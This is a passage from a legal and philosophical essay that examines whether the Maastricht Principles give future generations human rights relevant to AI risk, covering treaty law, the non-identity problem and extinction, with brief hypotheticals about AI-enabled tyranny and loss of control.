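The experts adopted the Principles about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the Commentary, Basson and colleagues took account of another year and a half of developments, up to 30 September 2024. Expanding on the AI provision, they wrote that some forms of AI development "may pose serious threats to human existence and Earth ecosystems", and that people may not yet appreciate the nature and extent of these threats. They did not describe how AI could end human existence, cite anyone who thinks it might, or estimate how likely that is.

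Instead they turned to unemployment, labour market segregation and biased algorithms, using the work of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. They then discussed a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which covered surveillance, disinformation, the resources AI consumes and risks to peace and security. The advisory body thought it futile to try to list every AI risk, and preferred to ask who is most exposed to them. It did warn against passing the risks on to future generations, as it said had happened with climate change.

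The drafters come closest to discussing loss of control in their comments on surveillance, where they cite a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that AI and robotics with far-reaching consequences should remain under "meaningful human control". This is a good starting point for someone worried about permanent loss of control, but the drafters don't develop it.

The drafters also rely on the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights. They acknowledge that the treaty does not mention the rights of future generations, but it requires states that join to assess risks over the whole life of an AI system. Because many systems will operate into the future, the drafters conclude that states must also consider future generations. Most AI models are replaced within a few years, so this argument covers people born in 2030 much more easily than those born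 in 2080. The argument would need a further step to cover harm that outlasts the system that caused it.

An investor can therefore cite the Maastricht Principles as evidence that human rights experts consider AI a possible threat to future people. But the Principles add very little to the case that AI threatens human survival, so the investor will need other evidence for that claim.

### Existing law or a proposal

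Liebenberg and colleagues write that their text aims to "clarify the present state of international law" and affirm obligations that already bind states. They say it also offers a progressive interpretation and development of existing standards. A government breaks the law if it ignores a principle that clarifies existing law, but a principle that develops the law is only advice. The experts don't mark which of the 36 principles clarify the law and which develop it.

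This makes it easy to present all of them as settled law. In a Common Dreams opinion piece for the launch, the writer said the principles "clarify" that human rights do not expire.

The Maastricht Principles are soft law at most, because nobody who signed them had the power to make law. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations Rights*, a sceptical post on Völkerrechtsblog, describes them as non-binding. Under the statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), judges apply treaties, customary law and general principles of law, and use the writings of leading scholars only to help determine what the law is. The word "must" in a principle therefore has only as much legal force as the treaties, customary law or judgments that support it.

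Of the AI provisions, Principle 24(c) has the most legal support. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has held that a state breaches its treaty obligations if it fails to take reasonable measures against a foreseeable violation by a company, and Basson and colleagues cite several treaty bodies that apply similar reasoning across borders. Principle 24(c) extends this duty to victims who don't exist yet. Principle 19(f) has some support in treaties and declarations on biodiversity, genetics and medicine, though these are mostly about other technologies. Principle 17(m) looks like a proposal. In explaining it, the drafters cite no treaty, judgment or UN body to show that a state can violate the rights of people not yet born by developing AI.

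The drafters sometimes overstate what existing law contains. They write that international law "strictly prohibits" using weapons of mass destruction that pose an existential risk to human life. But the ICJ's 1996 opinion left open whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. The drafters also write that the ICJ has recognised that states' obligations extend to future generations, citing the 1996 opinion and a separate opinion by Judge Weeramantry. Barresi objected in the 1990s to this use of Weeramantry. In 2025 the ICJ still left the question undecided.

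### What follows from the lack of a time limit

In the preamble, the experts argue that no human rights instrument "contains a temporal limitation or limits rights to the present time". They conclude that human rights extend to future generations.

Their premise is correct, but it equally supports the weaker conclusion that human rights treaties may protect each person from birth, for as long as the treaties remain in force. Suppose a library's rules allow every member to borrow five books, and contain no expiry date. Someone who joins in 2080 will be able to borrow five books then, but they have no right to borrow any in 2026, and it would be odd to call them a member already.

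Lawyers at Lund University draw the opposite conclusion from the same treaties (Human Rights @ Lund, 2026). They point out that the treaties treat individual rights as belonging to people who are born and living, and that none addresses the rights of future generations. The one exception is the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects life "from the moment of conception", so governments evidently could write protection before birth into a treaty when they wanted to. In the other main UN human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states promise to ensure the rights of individuals within their territory and subject to their jurisdiction, which is difficult to apply to people who do not yet exist.

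Besides relying on silence, Basson and colleagues use the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, under which a court considers a treaty's wording, context and purpose, the records of its negotiation, and what states have done since.

Their evidence about wording is mixed. They cite Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in which all human beings "are born free and equal", and the preamble's reference to all members of the human family. The human family could include people alive in 2080, but "born" suggests that rights begin at birth. They quote a statement from the negotiations that the Declaration's drafters wanted to ensure that future generations "would enjoy" human rights. This is also consistent with people acquiring their rights at birth.

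The drafters also cite the UN committees that supervise the treaties. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee wrote that environmental damage threatens the ability of present and future generations to enjoy the right to life. The drafters write that the committee considers future generations entitled to that right, which is a stronger claim. In 2023 the Committee on the Rights of the Child went somewhat further than the Human Rights Committee by linking states' obligations to "children constantly arriving".

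They also point out that courts treat human rights treaties as living instruments, whose meaning can change as society does. In 1978, for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that birching a teenage boy was degrading, although many people would not have thought so when states signed the treaty. But recognising the rights of future generations would be a larger step than that judgment, because it would change who has rights, not just what those rights protect against.

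The Commentary's best argument relies on the fact that courts try to interpret human rights treaties so that the rights are effective in practice. If people in 2026 can destroy what people in 2080 will need to live, those later people will be born with rights that give them little protection. This is a strong reason to think that states must act now to protect them. It does not show whether future people already hold the rights or whether the living only owe duties for their sake, as the German court held in *Neubauer*. The drafters' summary of that case quotes the judges on sharing burdens between generations but leaves out their statement that future generations do not yet hold fundamental rights.

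State practice since the treaties were signed doesn't settle the matter either. Under the rule of interpretation that Basson and colleagues invoke, later practice counts when it establishes that the parties agree on what a treaty means. In 2022 the UN General Assembly associated sustainable development with "the full enjoyment of all human rights, for present and future generations". Araújo and Koessler, in a 2021 working paper that Basson and colleagues cite, found that 41% of the world's constitutions explicitly protect future generations, but a constitution can do so by setting a duty or a goal rather than a right. Governments could have shown agreement in the 2024 Declaration on Future Generations, but they referred to "needs and interests" instead of rights.

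So the claim in Principle 2 goes beyond existing law. The treaties will probably protect people born in 2080 once they are born, and support is growing for the view that states have duties to them before then. The proposal that future people are already entitled to human rights is respectable, but the lack of a time limit does not establish it.

### Who has used them since

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights cited the Maastricht Principles in November 2023, ten months after their adoption, in its judgment on pollution at La Oroya in Peru. According to the translation in the Commentary, the judges reasoned that the rights of future generations require states to guarantee children's human rights now and to do nothing that would put those rights at risk later. The court used "future generations" in a different sense from the Principles, because these children already exist and the experts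 had deliberately excluded them from the definition.

The law professor Aoife Nolan argues in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* (2024) that vague definitions of future generations are a common problem. She says they have hampered both the lawyers who bring environmental cases and the judges who decide them, particularly where children are concerned. Nolan, who endorsed the Maastricht Principles, warns in a passage the drafters quote that courts may end up using children's rights as "future generations rights by other means".

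This can harm children, because a judge who treats a ten-year-old mainly as a representative of the future may neglect what the child needs now. It also distorts the evidence on whether unborn people have rights. A court that protects a child against the climate of 2080 is protecting someone who already has rights under existing treaties, so its judgment does not show that people born in 2080 have those rights too. The drafters avoided the problem in their definition, but they also want young people to be able to sue on behalf of themselves and future generations. Courts that allow this will find it harder to distinguish the two groups.

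The Inter-American Court returned to the Maastricht Principles in its 2025 climate opinion, when it found an emerging trend towards treating future generations as rights holders. Vásquez Torreblanca (2025), in *Not Only Humans, Not Only the Present*, describes Latin America as a laboratory for legal innovation. At the ICJ, Judge Sebutinde also took the Principles into account in her separate opinion, but the majority did not decide what states owe future generations. Waswa argues in *Future Generations Have ‘Interests’* that the majority nonetheless made the interests of future generations something courts can rule on. Even if he is right, courts can protect those interests without recognising that future generations have rights.

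Fons Coomans, who helped to steer the project, told Maastricht University that the experts had also recommended the Principles to UN diplomats in New York, and that an early version of the 2024 declaration showed "we have inspired them". The definition of future generations is not good evidence of this, because Basson and colleagues cite a very similar one in a UN paper from September 2022, five months before the experts met in Maastricht to adopt theirs. Governments also left the rights of future generations out of the declaration.

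Individual experts may still spread the idea through their UN work. Deva, for instance, wrote a 2024 report to the UN Human Rights Council on the right to development of children and future generations.

The African Court's climate opinion will probably be the next important test of the Maastricht claim that future generations hold rights. The Pan African Lawyers Union requested the opinion in May 2025 with dozens of campaign groups and lawyers. The court will give it in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Le continent a-t-i un droit aux réparations climatiques ?* (2026). The claim will have support from a second regional court if the judges recognise future generations as rights holders, but it will remain largely an Inter-American idea if they mention only interests or equity.

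### Objections to the whole approach

Lawrence suggests that the ICJ may have held back because it feared that a ruling for future generations would seem to favour rich countries over poor ones. The legal scholar Stephen Humphreys had made a similar argument about climate change in *Against future generations* (2022). He objects to treating future generations as the people to whom the living are responsible. He thinks this language, with its ideas of sacrifice and legacy, obscures important distinctions. In his view, people who use it take on responsibilities to an abstract future while avoiding urgent ones to those alive today.

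For example, a rich government could announce a plan to protect the people of 2080 while refusing to pay for flood damage in Bangladesh in 2026. The flood victims can complain about the refusal, but people who haven't been born can't complain that the plan is inadequate. Similarly, an AI investor could commission a long study of human extinction while ignoring the people who live next to a developer's data centres.

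Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023), in *In Defence of Future Generations*, reply that Humphreys takes too narrow a view. They draw on Indigenous law and environmental cases to show that people in many traditions have thought about obligations between generations, and they believe the idea can help make international law more just. They also want scholars to work with communities directly affected by environmental damage, so that the discussion stays connected to real experience. Wewerinke-Singh was one of the seven drafters of the Maastricht Principles, so she was defending her own project.

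Lawrence, who replied separately to Humphreys in 2023, continues to argue that the law can serve both groups. His 2026 analysis of the ICJ opinion treats the Inter-American Court's opinion as evidence that judges can begin to balance the two. He also thinks that if the law concentrates only on present action, it can fail to account fully for damage that gets worse over time. Humphreys answered both replies in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

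The Maastricht experts tried to rule out the neglect that Humphreys fears. Principle 7 requires states to remedy violations against people now alive, both for their own sake and to avoid passing the harm on. A government that ignored flood victims in the name of future generations would therefore violate the Principles as written. But Humphreys is concerned with how people use the language in practice, and a government can still quote Principle 2 and ignore Principle 7.

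His argument is strongest when money or attention given to the future is taken from the living. That is often true of climate policy, but less often of efforts to prevent AI catastrophes. A safety test that stops a model from helping to start a pandemic protects both people in 2026 and people in 2080. His objection also doesn't show that future people have no rights, since people can misuse a sound legal claim.

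In *No Future for Future Generations*, Jones (2025) argues that international environmental law treats only some humans as future generations, and that the concept leaves out other living things. The drafters partly address these concerns. In the Commentary they insist that future generations are distinct individuals, groups and peoples, some of whom will inherit the effects of colonialism and racism. They also want states to uphold the rights of nature, but the future generations in Principle 1 are still human.

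The first part of her objection also applies to investors. A manager at a Danish pension fund who thinks about someone born in 2080 may well imagine a Dane. According to UN estimates cited by Basson and colleagues, more than 10 billion people will be born before the end of this century, most of them in countries that are now poor or middle-income. Few of them will have a parent or grandparent with a pension at the fund.

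## Whether people who do not yet exist can have rights

The Maastricht experts went further than existing law when they wrote that future generations are already entitled to human rights. Governments could establish those rights in law by signing a treaty, but two philosophical objections would remain. One is that people who don't exist can't have anything, including rights. The other is that hardly anything we do now can harm people born in 2080, because if we had acted differently they would never have been born.

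### The non-existence objection

In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George argued that future generations cannot have rights because they are not here to have them. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek made the same argument in a 2001 book. Griffith (2017), in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, reduces it to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Future people do not exist.
2. Someone who does not exist cannot have rights.
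3. Therefore, future people cannot have rights.

Griffith rejects the first premise. Eternalism holds that past, present and future are equally real, so someone in 2080 is far away in time, much as someone in Bangladesh is far away from Denmark. But other philosophers think only the present exists, and it would be odd if a pension fund had to decide which view is right before it could know whom it might wrong.

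Someone who doesn't exist in 2026 has no rights in 2026, but that doesn't rule out people in 2026 violating the rights that person will have in 2080.

Suppose a man hides a bomb under a school and sets it to explode in 100 years. When it goes off, it kills children who have a right to life, and he has violated that right, even though he died long before. Beckerman and Pasek discussed a similar bomb, set to explode after 200 years. They agreed that it would harm people but denied that it would violate their rights, because the victims had no rights when the bomber planted it.

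This is hard to believe, especially if the delay is shorter. With a ten-year timer, some of the victims might be eleven years old and others nine. On Beckerman and Pasek's view, the bomber violates the rights of the eleven-year-olds but not those of the nine-year-olds.

Their argument assumes that a right and the matching duty must exist at the same time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, Lukas Meyer explains why they needn't. Future people will have rights, those rights will depend on the interests they have then, and what we do now can damage those interests. Herrler (2022), in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, quotes Derek Bell, who thinks all duties based on human rights work this way, since actions come before their effects. For example, a restaurant's duty to keep its kitchen clean in the morning protects the people who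 will eat there in the evening.

The emphasis on interests goes back to Feinberg (1974), who argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* that a being can have rights only if it can have interests. Rocks have no interests and therefore no rights, and Feinberg said the same of whole species, but he accepted that future generations have rights. We don't know who will be alive in 2080, but we know they will have an interest in not starving. Feinberg assumed that there would still be human beings in five hundred years, and his argument depends on this assumption because extinction would leave no later interests to protect.

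Some philosophers hold instead that having a right means being able to enforce the matching duty or release someone from it. *Changing Perspectives on Natural Resource Heritage, Human Rights, and Intergenerational Justice* (Skillington 2018) discusses sceptics including Hillel Steiner, who asks how anyone could enforce a right against people who are no longer alive. For example, nobody in 2080 can demand anything of a fund manager in 2026. But a newborn baby can't demand anything either, and human rights treaties protect babies, so this theory is a poor guide to human rights.

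Beckerman and Pasek also argued that people can't have a right to something that no longer exists. If Billy destroys Tommy's toy, Tommy may deserve compensation, but he no longer has a right to that toy. They thought that people in 2080 similarly can't have a right to resources that ran out before they were born. This argument would have a strange result if a small group used AI to seize permanent power in 2050. Nobody in 2080 could restore self-government, so nobody would have a right to it. The more thoroughly we destroyed something, the less we would owe the people who had to live without it. Griffith replies that the duty only has to be possible to fulfil at the time people have it. People in 2026 can still prevent such a seizure of power.

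Campos (2018) raises a harder problem in *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*. The rights people hold in 2080 will depend on their actual interests, but in 2026 we can only guess what they will want. Campos doubts that the right we try to respect now is the one they will have. They might, for example, prefer to let AI systems run their government. Herrler avoids much of this difficulty by focusing on basic needs such as food, clean water and a safe place to live, which are unlikely to change.

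The non-existence objection therefore refutes only the claim that people born in 2080 already have rights. This counts against Principle 2 if the experts meant "are legally entitled" literally, and it supports the German court's statement that future generations do not yet hold fundamental rights. But it makes little difference to the fund, because any duty the fund has would apply now even if the rights begin later.

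### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of the second objection in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a few months earlier or later, they would have had a different child, and you would not exist. Anything that changes when people have children, or with whom, therefore changes who is born. The European Commission has estimated that its Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home.

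AI could easily have a larger effect. Suppose that in 2027 governments and developers choose whether to deploy powerful AI quickly or slowly. If they do it quickly, an accountant in Copenhagen loses her job, retrains in Aarhus and has children with a man she meets there. If they do it slowly, she keeps her job and has children with a colleague. Most couples would get together either way, but many would conceive a month or a year earlier or later, and so have different children. Those children would meet different people in turn. By 2100, practically everyone under seventy would owe their existence to the choice made in 2027.

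Now suppose that fast deployment goes badly. In 2100 a small group uses AI to watch everyone and punish dissent, and nobody can remove it. Sara, who was born in 2080, has enough to eat, friends she loves and no political freedom. Can she say that the people who chose fast deployment violated her rights? Parfit's reasoning suggests that she can't:

1. If they had chosen slow deployment, Sara would never have existed.
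2. Her life is worth living.
3. So their choice did not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. An act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. An act violates someone's rights only if it harms them.
6. Therefore, their choice did not violate Sara's rights.

The same reasoning applies to nearly everyone else her age, so a decision that took away the freedom of billions of people would have violated the rights of hardly any of them.

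It is hard to deny that Sara owes her existence to fast deployment. Some philosophers try to limit the problem to acts without which a person *could* not have existed, and Sara could conceivably have existed anyway, if the same egg and sperm had met. But the chance of that is so small that this limit doesn't help much. The premise that her life is worth living would fail under a tyranny that made people suffer so much that it would have been better for them not to be born. Short of extinction, most outcomes people fear from AI would probably not be as bad as that for most of those living through them.

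In *Do we owe a Duty to Future Generations* (1990), the American lawyer D'Amato went further than Parfit, drawing on chaos theory to argue that even a small intervention in the environment would eventually change who was born. If so, the man who hid the bomb under the school has a defence too. His digging held up a few passers-by, and within a century this led to classrooms full of children who would not otherwise have existed. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse, which is a good reason to doubt the argument's claims about harm and rights.

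### Rights as minimum standards

In 1986 the philosopher James Woodward questioned whether an act must leave someone worse off to violate their rights. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saves his life, but the airline still violates his right to equal treatment.

Simon Caney and Meyer question the definition of harm instead. They treat rights as protecting a threshold below which nobody should have to live. An act can harm Sara by causing her to live below it, even if she would not otherwise have existed. She is worse off than she *ought* to be, and we don't need to compare her life with never having been born.

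Parfit considered the reply that someone like Sara would waive her right, since she is glad to be alive and could not have existed without the violation. But Meyer points out that she can be glad to exist and still have a legitimate complaint about how others treated her. Waiver also fits poorly with human rights, which the Universal Declaration calls "inalienable".

Campos raises the further puzzle that Sara's right seems impossible to respect, because if people in 2027 had chosen slow deployment, Sara would not have existed to benefit. A comparison with promises suggests an answer. I should not promise to repay a loan if I know that I can't, even though not promising doesn't fulfil anyone's right to repayment. In the same way, we can have a duty not to create a situation in which people will have rights that we have already made impossible to satisfy.

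The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to set the threshold. If it is our own standard of living, we fail future people whenever we leave them less than we have, however comfortable they are. If we must always prioritise whoever is worse off, we might have to make enormous sacrifices for the vast number of people who could live after us. Meyer favours a threshold of having enough to meet basic needs. But Sara has enough to eat, and Caney bases his argument about climate change on the rights to life, health and subsistence, none of which she has clearly lost. Her complaint succeeds only if the threshold includes political freedom and privacy. Human rights treaties protect both, so the threshold approach supports her complaint better in human rights law than it would under a narrower standard.

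It also misses some harms. In Meyer's example, a thief steals a rich man's convertible. The man is still far above any reasonable threshold, yet the thief has clearly harmed him. One fix is to say that an act harms someone if it either puts them below the threshold or makes them worse off than they would have been. This covers the rich man, but it may give less weight to future people. If an AI disaster impoverished someone already alive, it would harm them in both ways, whereas it would harm Sara only by putting her below the threshold.

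Parfit would have resisted that difference. He imagined two medical programmes that prevent the same disability in the same number of children. One treats babies in the womb, and the other treats women before they conceive, so that they have different, healthy children a little later. He thought it made no moral difference which programme a government cancelled. Anyone who uses the either-or definition of harm has to explain why treating the babies already in the womb does not matter more.

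These drawbacks are real, but they affect where to draw the line and how much weight to give different victims. They don't show that nobody can violate Sara's rights. For human rights, this is the most convincing reply to Parfit.

### Rights held by generations

Brown Weiss's group rights are another possible answer, because generations hold them "regardless of the number and identity" of their members, in the wording published by the United Nations University. The generation alive in 2100 would have a right to a planet in good condition whether or not it included Sara.

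D'Amato asked whether a group would still be the same group if someone wiped out and replaced every member. The answer depends on what kind of group a generation is. If it is a collection of particular people, fast and slow deployment would produce different generations, and the non-identity problem applies to them as it does to Sara. If it is more like the office of president, it could be the same generation with different people in it. But an office can't suffer, and it is unclear why we should care about harm to a generation if we have not wronged anyone in it.

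Brown Weiss also gave individual rights to the members of a living generation. This is attractive because a generation could inherit a healthy planet while a minority of its members lived as slaves. But it means Sara still has to explain how people in 2027 could have violated *her* rights.

Skillington uses a version based on the work of the philosopher Joseph Raz. On this view, no single future person's interest in clean air or water is strong enough to justify a duty on everyone now alive, but the combined interests of all future people are. Combining interests may justify a stronger duty than one person could claim, but it doesn't remove the non-identity problem, because the group's right still depends on the interests of its members.

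Group rights are more useful for peoples that already exist. The Sámi are a people now and will presumably still be one in 2100, though with different members. If an AI company helped destroy their ability to govern themselves, it would harm a group that has rights today. Basson and colleagues make the related point that people can go to court to protect the descendants of Indigenous Peoples in a particular region. But group rights cover only harms to a people as such, and many of the worst effects of AI might fall on individuals.

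### Duties without rights for future people

We could also say that fast deployment is wrong because it leads to a worse world, even if it wrongs nobody. Philosophers call this an impersonal view. Brown Weiss (1990) notes in *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment* that the philosopher Bryan Norton argued for something similar in environmental ethics. Norton thought that rights belong to individuals, so it was better to recognise general obligations to protect environmental systems than to talk about the rights of future generations.

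This avoids both objections, but some impersonal theories lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains. If a world is better the more total happiness it contains, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all have excellent lives.

An impersonal view would also change what an AI investor has to do. Under the UN Guiding Principles, medical benefits can't make up for a failure to respect human rights. If nobody's rights are at stake, an investor could argue that faster cures outweigh the risk of tyranny. That argument might be correct, but it would belong in a general ethical assessment, and the human rights review would not cover Sara.

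According to Campos, the philosopher David Boonin accepts the conclusion that a choice can't harm people who owe their existence to it, or violate their rights, and thinks this is closer to common sense than it looks. It implies that parents do nothing wrong if they choose to conceive a blind child when they could have conceived a sighted one. It would also imply that the people who chose fast deployment did not wrong Sara. Boonin's position is consistent, but most people would find it harder to accept than the idea that an act can violate someone's rights without making them worse off.

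Anca Gheaus suggests a way to protect later generations without relying on their rights. She argues that adults owe it to children who are alive now to leave enough for indefinitely many generations. Today's children have a powerful interest in being able to raise children of their own, who will have the same interest. A child born in 2025 exists and has rights under current treaties, and neither the 2027 decision nor anything after it can change who that child is. The drawback is that Sara has no complaint of her own if someone ruins her life, because the duty they failed in was owed to people of her grandparents' age.

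### The residents of Mumbai in 2180

In their commentary on Principle 1, Basson and colleagues cite Parfit's chapter on the non-identity problem, but only for the point that we can't identify particular future people. They reply with the example of Mumbai's residents in 2180, which they take from Fons Coomans and colleagues.

This is a good answer to the objection that we can't owe anything to people whose names we don't know. A company that poisons a river doesn't know who will drink from it, but it still violates their rights. Meyer also treats our ignorance of future individuals as a separate problem from Parfit's, and a less serious one.

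Knowing who will live in the future would not solve Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose we had two complete lists of the people who would live in Mumbai in 2180, one if AI were deployed quickly and one if it were deployed slowly. Probably no one would be on both lists, so the people on the first list could not say that slow deployment would have been better for them.

The drafters could have used Caney's reply. They write about future people who will be "denied fundamental rights" unless we change our conduct, and we can deny people a basic minimum without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. But the drafters don't make this argument in their commentary on the definition. They also can't rely on Brown Weiss's group rights alone, because their definition of future generations includes individuals.

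### Discrimination by date of birth

Herrler adds an argument from equality. He starts from the view that people have human rights from birth, whoever they turn out to be, and that the rights they will have give us duties now. He then asks whether it is discrimination to expose people to greater dangers because they were born later.

Human rights treaties don't list date of birth among the prohibited grounds of discrimination. The Universal Declaration mentions "birth", but the UN committee that interprets the same word in the treaty on economic and social rights takes it to mean circumstances such as whether someone's parents were married. However, the Declaration's list ends with "other status", so it can include new grounds. Date of birth differs from age. A rule that disadvantages 20-year-olds may even out over a lifetime, because everyone who lives long enough is 20 for a year, but nobody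 can change when they were born.

Most such discrimination would be indirect. An AI developer that tested its models only for dangers likely to appear within five years would leave people born later with less protection, even if it had no wish to harm them. Herrler draws on the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau's account of why discrimination is wrong. He doubts that her idea that discrimination treats a group as inferior fits future generations well. He finds it more helpful to ask whether people can decide how to live without having to consider their date of birth in every choice, and whether they have access to basic goods.

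He says in a note that rights-based approaches can get around the non-identity problem more easily than others, but he does not show how. His argument has one advantage here, because we decide whether someone has suffered discrimination by comparing them with another person, not with how they would otherwise have fared. Sara can point out that people in 2027 protected their own freedom more carefully than hers, even though she would not exist if they had done otherwise.

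But the equality argument doesn't cover every case. If fast deployment took freedom away from everyone, young and old, within a few years, Sara would be treated no worse than people born in 1990. And if people in 2080 were richer than we are, it would be harder to say that we had discriminated against them by leaving them a somewhat greater risk. Herrler accepts that caring about short-term success is not always wrong. He mainly wants decision-makers to have to justify choices that disadvantage people born later. The developer with the five-year tests would have to explain why it stopped at five years.

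## Which AI catastrophes would violate the rights of future people

Sara can complain about what people did in 2027 because she is alive in 2100 to feel the loss of her freedom. If AI had killed everyone in 2079, a year before her birth, she would never have existed to complain. Read literally, the Maastricht Principles imply that this worse catastrophe would leave her without a grievance, which seems strange.

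### The gap in Principle 1

Liebenberg and colleagues protect only generations that "will exist". The UN (2024) has the same restriction in guidance for its own agencies, although it adds that future generations may include an infinite number of people. Both texts leave out anyone who never comes to exist, which leads to this argument:

1. The Maastricht Principles give rights to people who will exist.
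2. If AI kills everyone, nobody will exist afterwards.
3. Therefore, the people who would have lived after the catastrophe have no rights under the Principles.
4. Therefore, extinction does not violate their rights.

If only people who will exist can have their rights violated, then, perversely, a catastrophe that kills everyone can violate fewer future people's rights than one that leaves survivors. Suppose someone uses AI to design a virus, and it kills everyone except 10,000 people on remote islands. The islanders' descendants will have a complaint about the world they were born into. If the virus kills the islanders too, there will be no descendants whose rights it could violate.

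Anyone born between now and the catastrophe is also a future person, which narrows the gap. About 130 million babies are born each year, so extinction in 2060 would kill roughly four billion people who did not exist in 2026, the oldest of them aged 33. They fit the definition in Principle 1, and killing them would violate their right to life. The gap then affects only people who would have been born after 2060. But if extinction came in 2028, hardly any of the victims would be future people in the Maastricht sense.

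The drafters clearly didn't mean to leave extinction out. In Principle 9 they ask for a "strong approach to precaution" when conduct threatens irreparable harm to "the Earth's ability to sustain human life". This wording fits AI badly, since a virus that killed every human would leave the planet as habitable as before. They also mention harm to humanity's common biological and cultural heritage, which fits better. But they seem to have taken survival for granted when they defined future generations. Basson and colleagues explain that future generations "will be the descendants" of people now living.

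### People who would otherwise have existed

The simplest repair is to read "will exist" as "would exist if nobody had prevented it". The generations after 2060 would then count.

If everyone who could exist had a right to be born, no choice could respect everyone's rights. A couple who use contraception may prevent the birth of someone who would otherwise have existed. Fast and slow deployment of AI would lead to the births of different people, so a government that chose either would prevent the births of billions of people who would have lived under the other.

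Even if we applied the wider reading only to whole generations, which no single couple can prevent, everyone together could still prevent one by not having children. In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon imagines the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group, persuading most people not to have children. She wants to avoid any theory on which they would have a duty to procreate, because the freedom not to have children is central on any account of liberty.

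The wider reading also doesn't include a right that extinction would violate. The right to life protects people against killing, but neither it nor any other right in the Maastricht Principles entitles anyone to be conceived. Many philosophers think there is no right to be brought into existence, because if a couple decide not to have a child, nobody misses out.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to exist. Their position has some support from Parfit, who thought that being created could be good for someone even though never existing would not have been worse for them. But if possible people do have such a claim, it must be weak enough that any couple may choose not to have children, so it is not much like a human right.

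### A right of humanity or of peoples to continue

A group that exists today could instead have a right to continue existing. The Danes, for example, are already a people with a right to self-determination, which they couldn't exercise if they were all dead. Article 20 of the African Charter is more direct and gives all peoples a "right to existence". Human extinction would violate the rights of every people on Earth, and they all exist now, so the wording of Principle 1 is not an obstacle.

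It is harder to treat humanity as a single holder of rights. McKinnon discusses the philosopher Larry May, who compares humanity to a club. A club has an interest in its members' safety, because harm to them could damage its reputation or even end it. Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman reply that the Nazis harmed the humanity of their Jewish victims, which is different from harming humanity itself. If someone kills every member of a club, we should mourn the members, and the loss of the club itself seems to add little.

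A people's collective rights add little when AI kills everyone, because the killing already violates each member's right to life. They matter more when a people disappears without anyone killing its members, for example because an AI-run economy scatters them and their children grow up without the people's language.

### Duties to people who will probably exist

There will probably be people in 2080, though nobody knows for certain. An AI developer can't ignore them on the grounds that its own product might stop them from existing. In the same way, a builder working on a school that opens next year has to make the roof safe for pupils who haven't enrolled yet, and can't justify using cheap beams by pointing out that the school might burn down before it opens.

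The builder has to keep the pupils safe if they come, but he doesn't have to make sure that any do. Similarly, a duty to protect people who will probably exist is not a duty to bring them into existence, so it does not forbid extinction as such.

The Maastricht Principles still cover most of the decisions that could lead to extinction. If a developer loses control of a powerful AI system, the system might kill everyone, wreck civilisation or leave the survivors under its permanent control, and the developer can't choose which. Under Principle 16, states must avoid conduct that they ought to foresee will create "a substantial risk of violations", so a state can breach its obligation by creating the risk. A government that deployed such a system in 2027 would breach its obligation to future people at that point, because of the danger of collapse or tyranny, even if extinction followed.

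This is the best of the repairs because it needs no new right and no change to the definition. It would fail only for a technology that could cause extinction and nothing else, and AI could have other effects too.

### What else is wrong with extinction

Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad in any way beyond the deaths and suffering of the people it happened to. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four possible reasons why it might be wrong:

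- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would make living people suffer or die.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

She accepts only the last two. She is a contractualist, so she thinks, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably object to any principle that allowed it. People who never exist can't object, and neither can civilisation. On this view, it matters a great deal how humanity ends. Everyone alive would have an overwhelming objection to being killed by AI systems, but it is hard to see who could object if the last generation freely chose not to have children and lived contentedly to the end.

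Parfit thought this missed most of what was at stake. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. He reasoned that the survivors of the first war could have descendants with valuable lives, who would go on making progress in ethics and other fields.

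In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) contrasts two explanations of why we should want humanity to last. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a natural wonder might be. On the second view, the right response to that value is to try to sustain humanity, and we can regret extinction without thinking we have failed anyone who was never born.

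Frick also discusses the common intuition that adding happy people to the world is neutral, and the philosopher John Broome's objection to it. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out things that are clearly bad. The deaths of eight billion people would be terrible. But if the absence of all later generations is neutral, in the sense that we can't rank the world with them against the world without them, we may also be unable to rank extinction below survival. Anyone who finds the intuition attractive has to explain how to avoid this absurd result.

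Samuel Scheffler argues that living people have a stake in humanity's survival. He asks us to imagine learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our own death. He thinks many of us would lose interest in projects such as curing cancer, and perhaps in ordinary pleasures too, because much of what we value depends on other people living after us. Gheaus's argument also rests on an interest of living people, in her case children's interest in becoming parents.

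These arguments give a pension fund good reasons to care about extinction, but Parfit's and Frick's don't show that extinction would violate anyone's rights. The fund doesn't need them for its human rights review, because nobody disputes that people alive today have a right to life.

### Who would hold which rights

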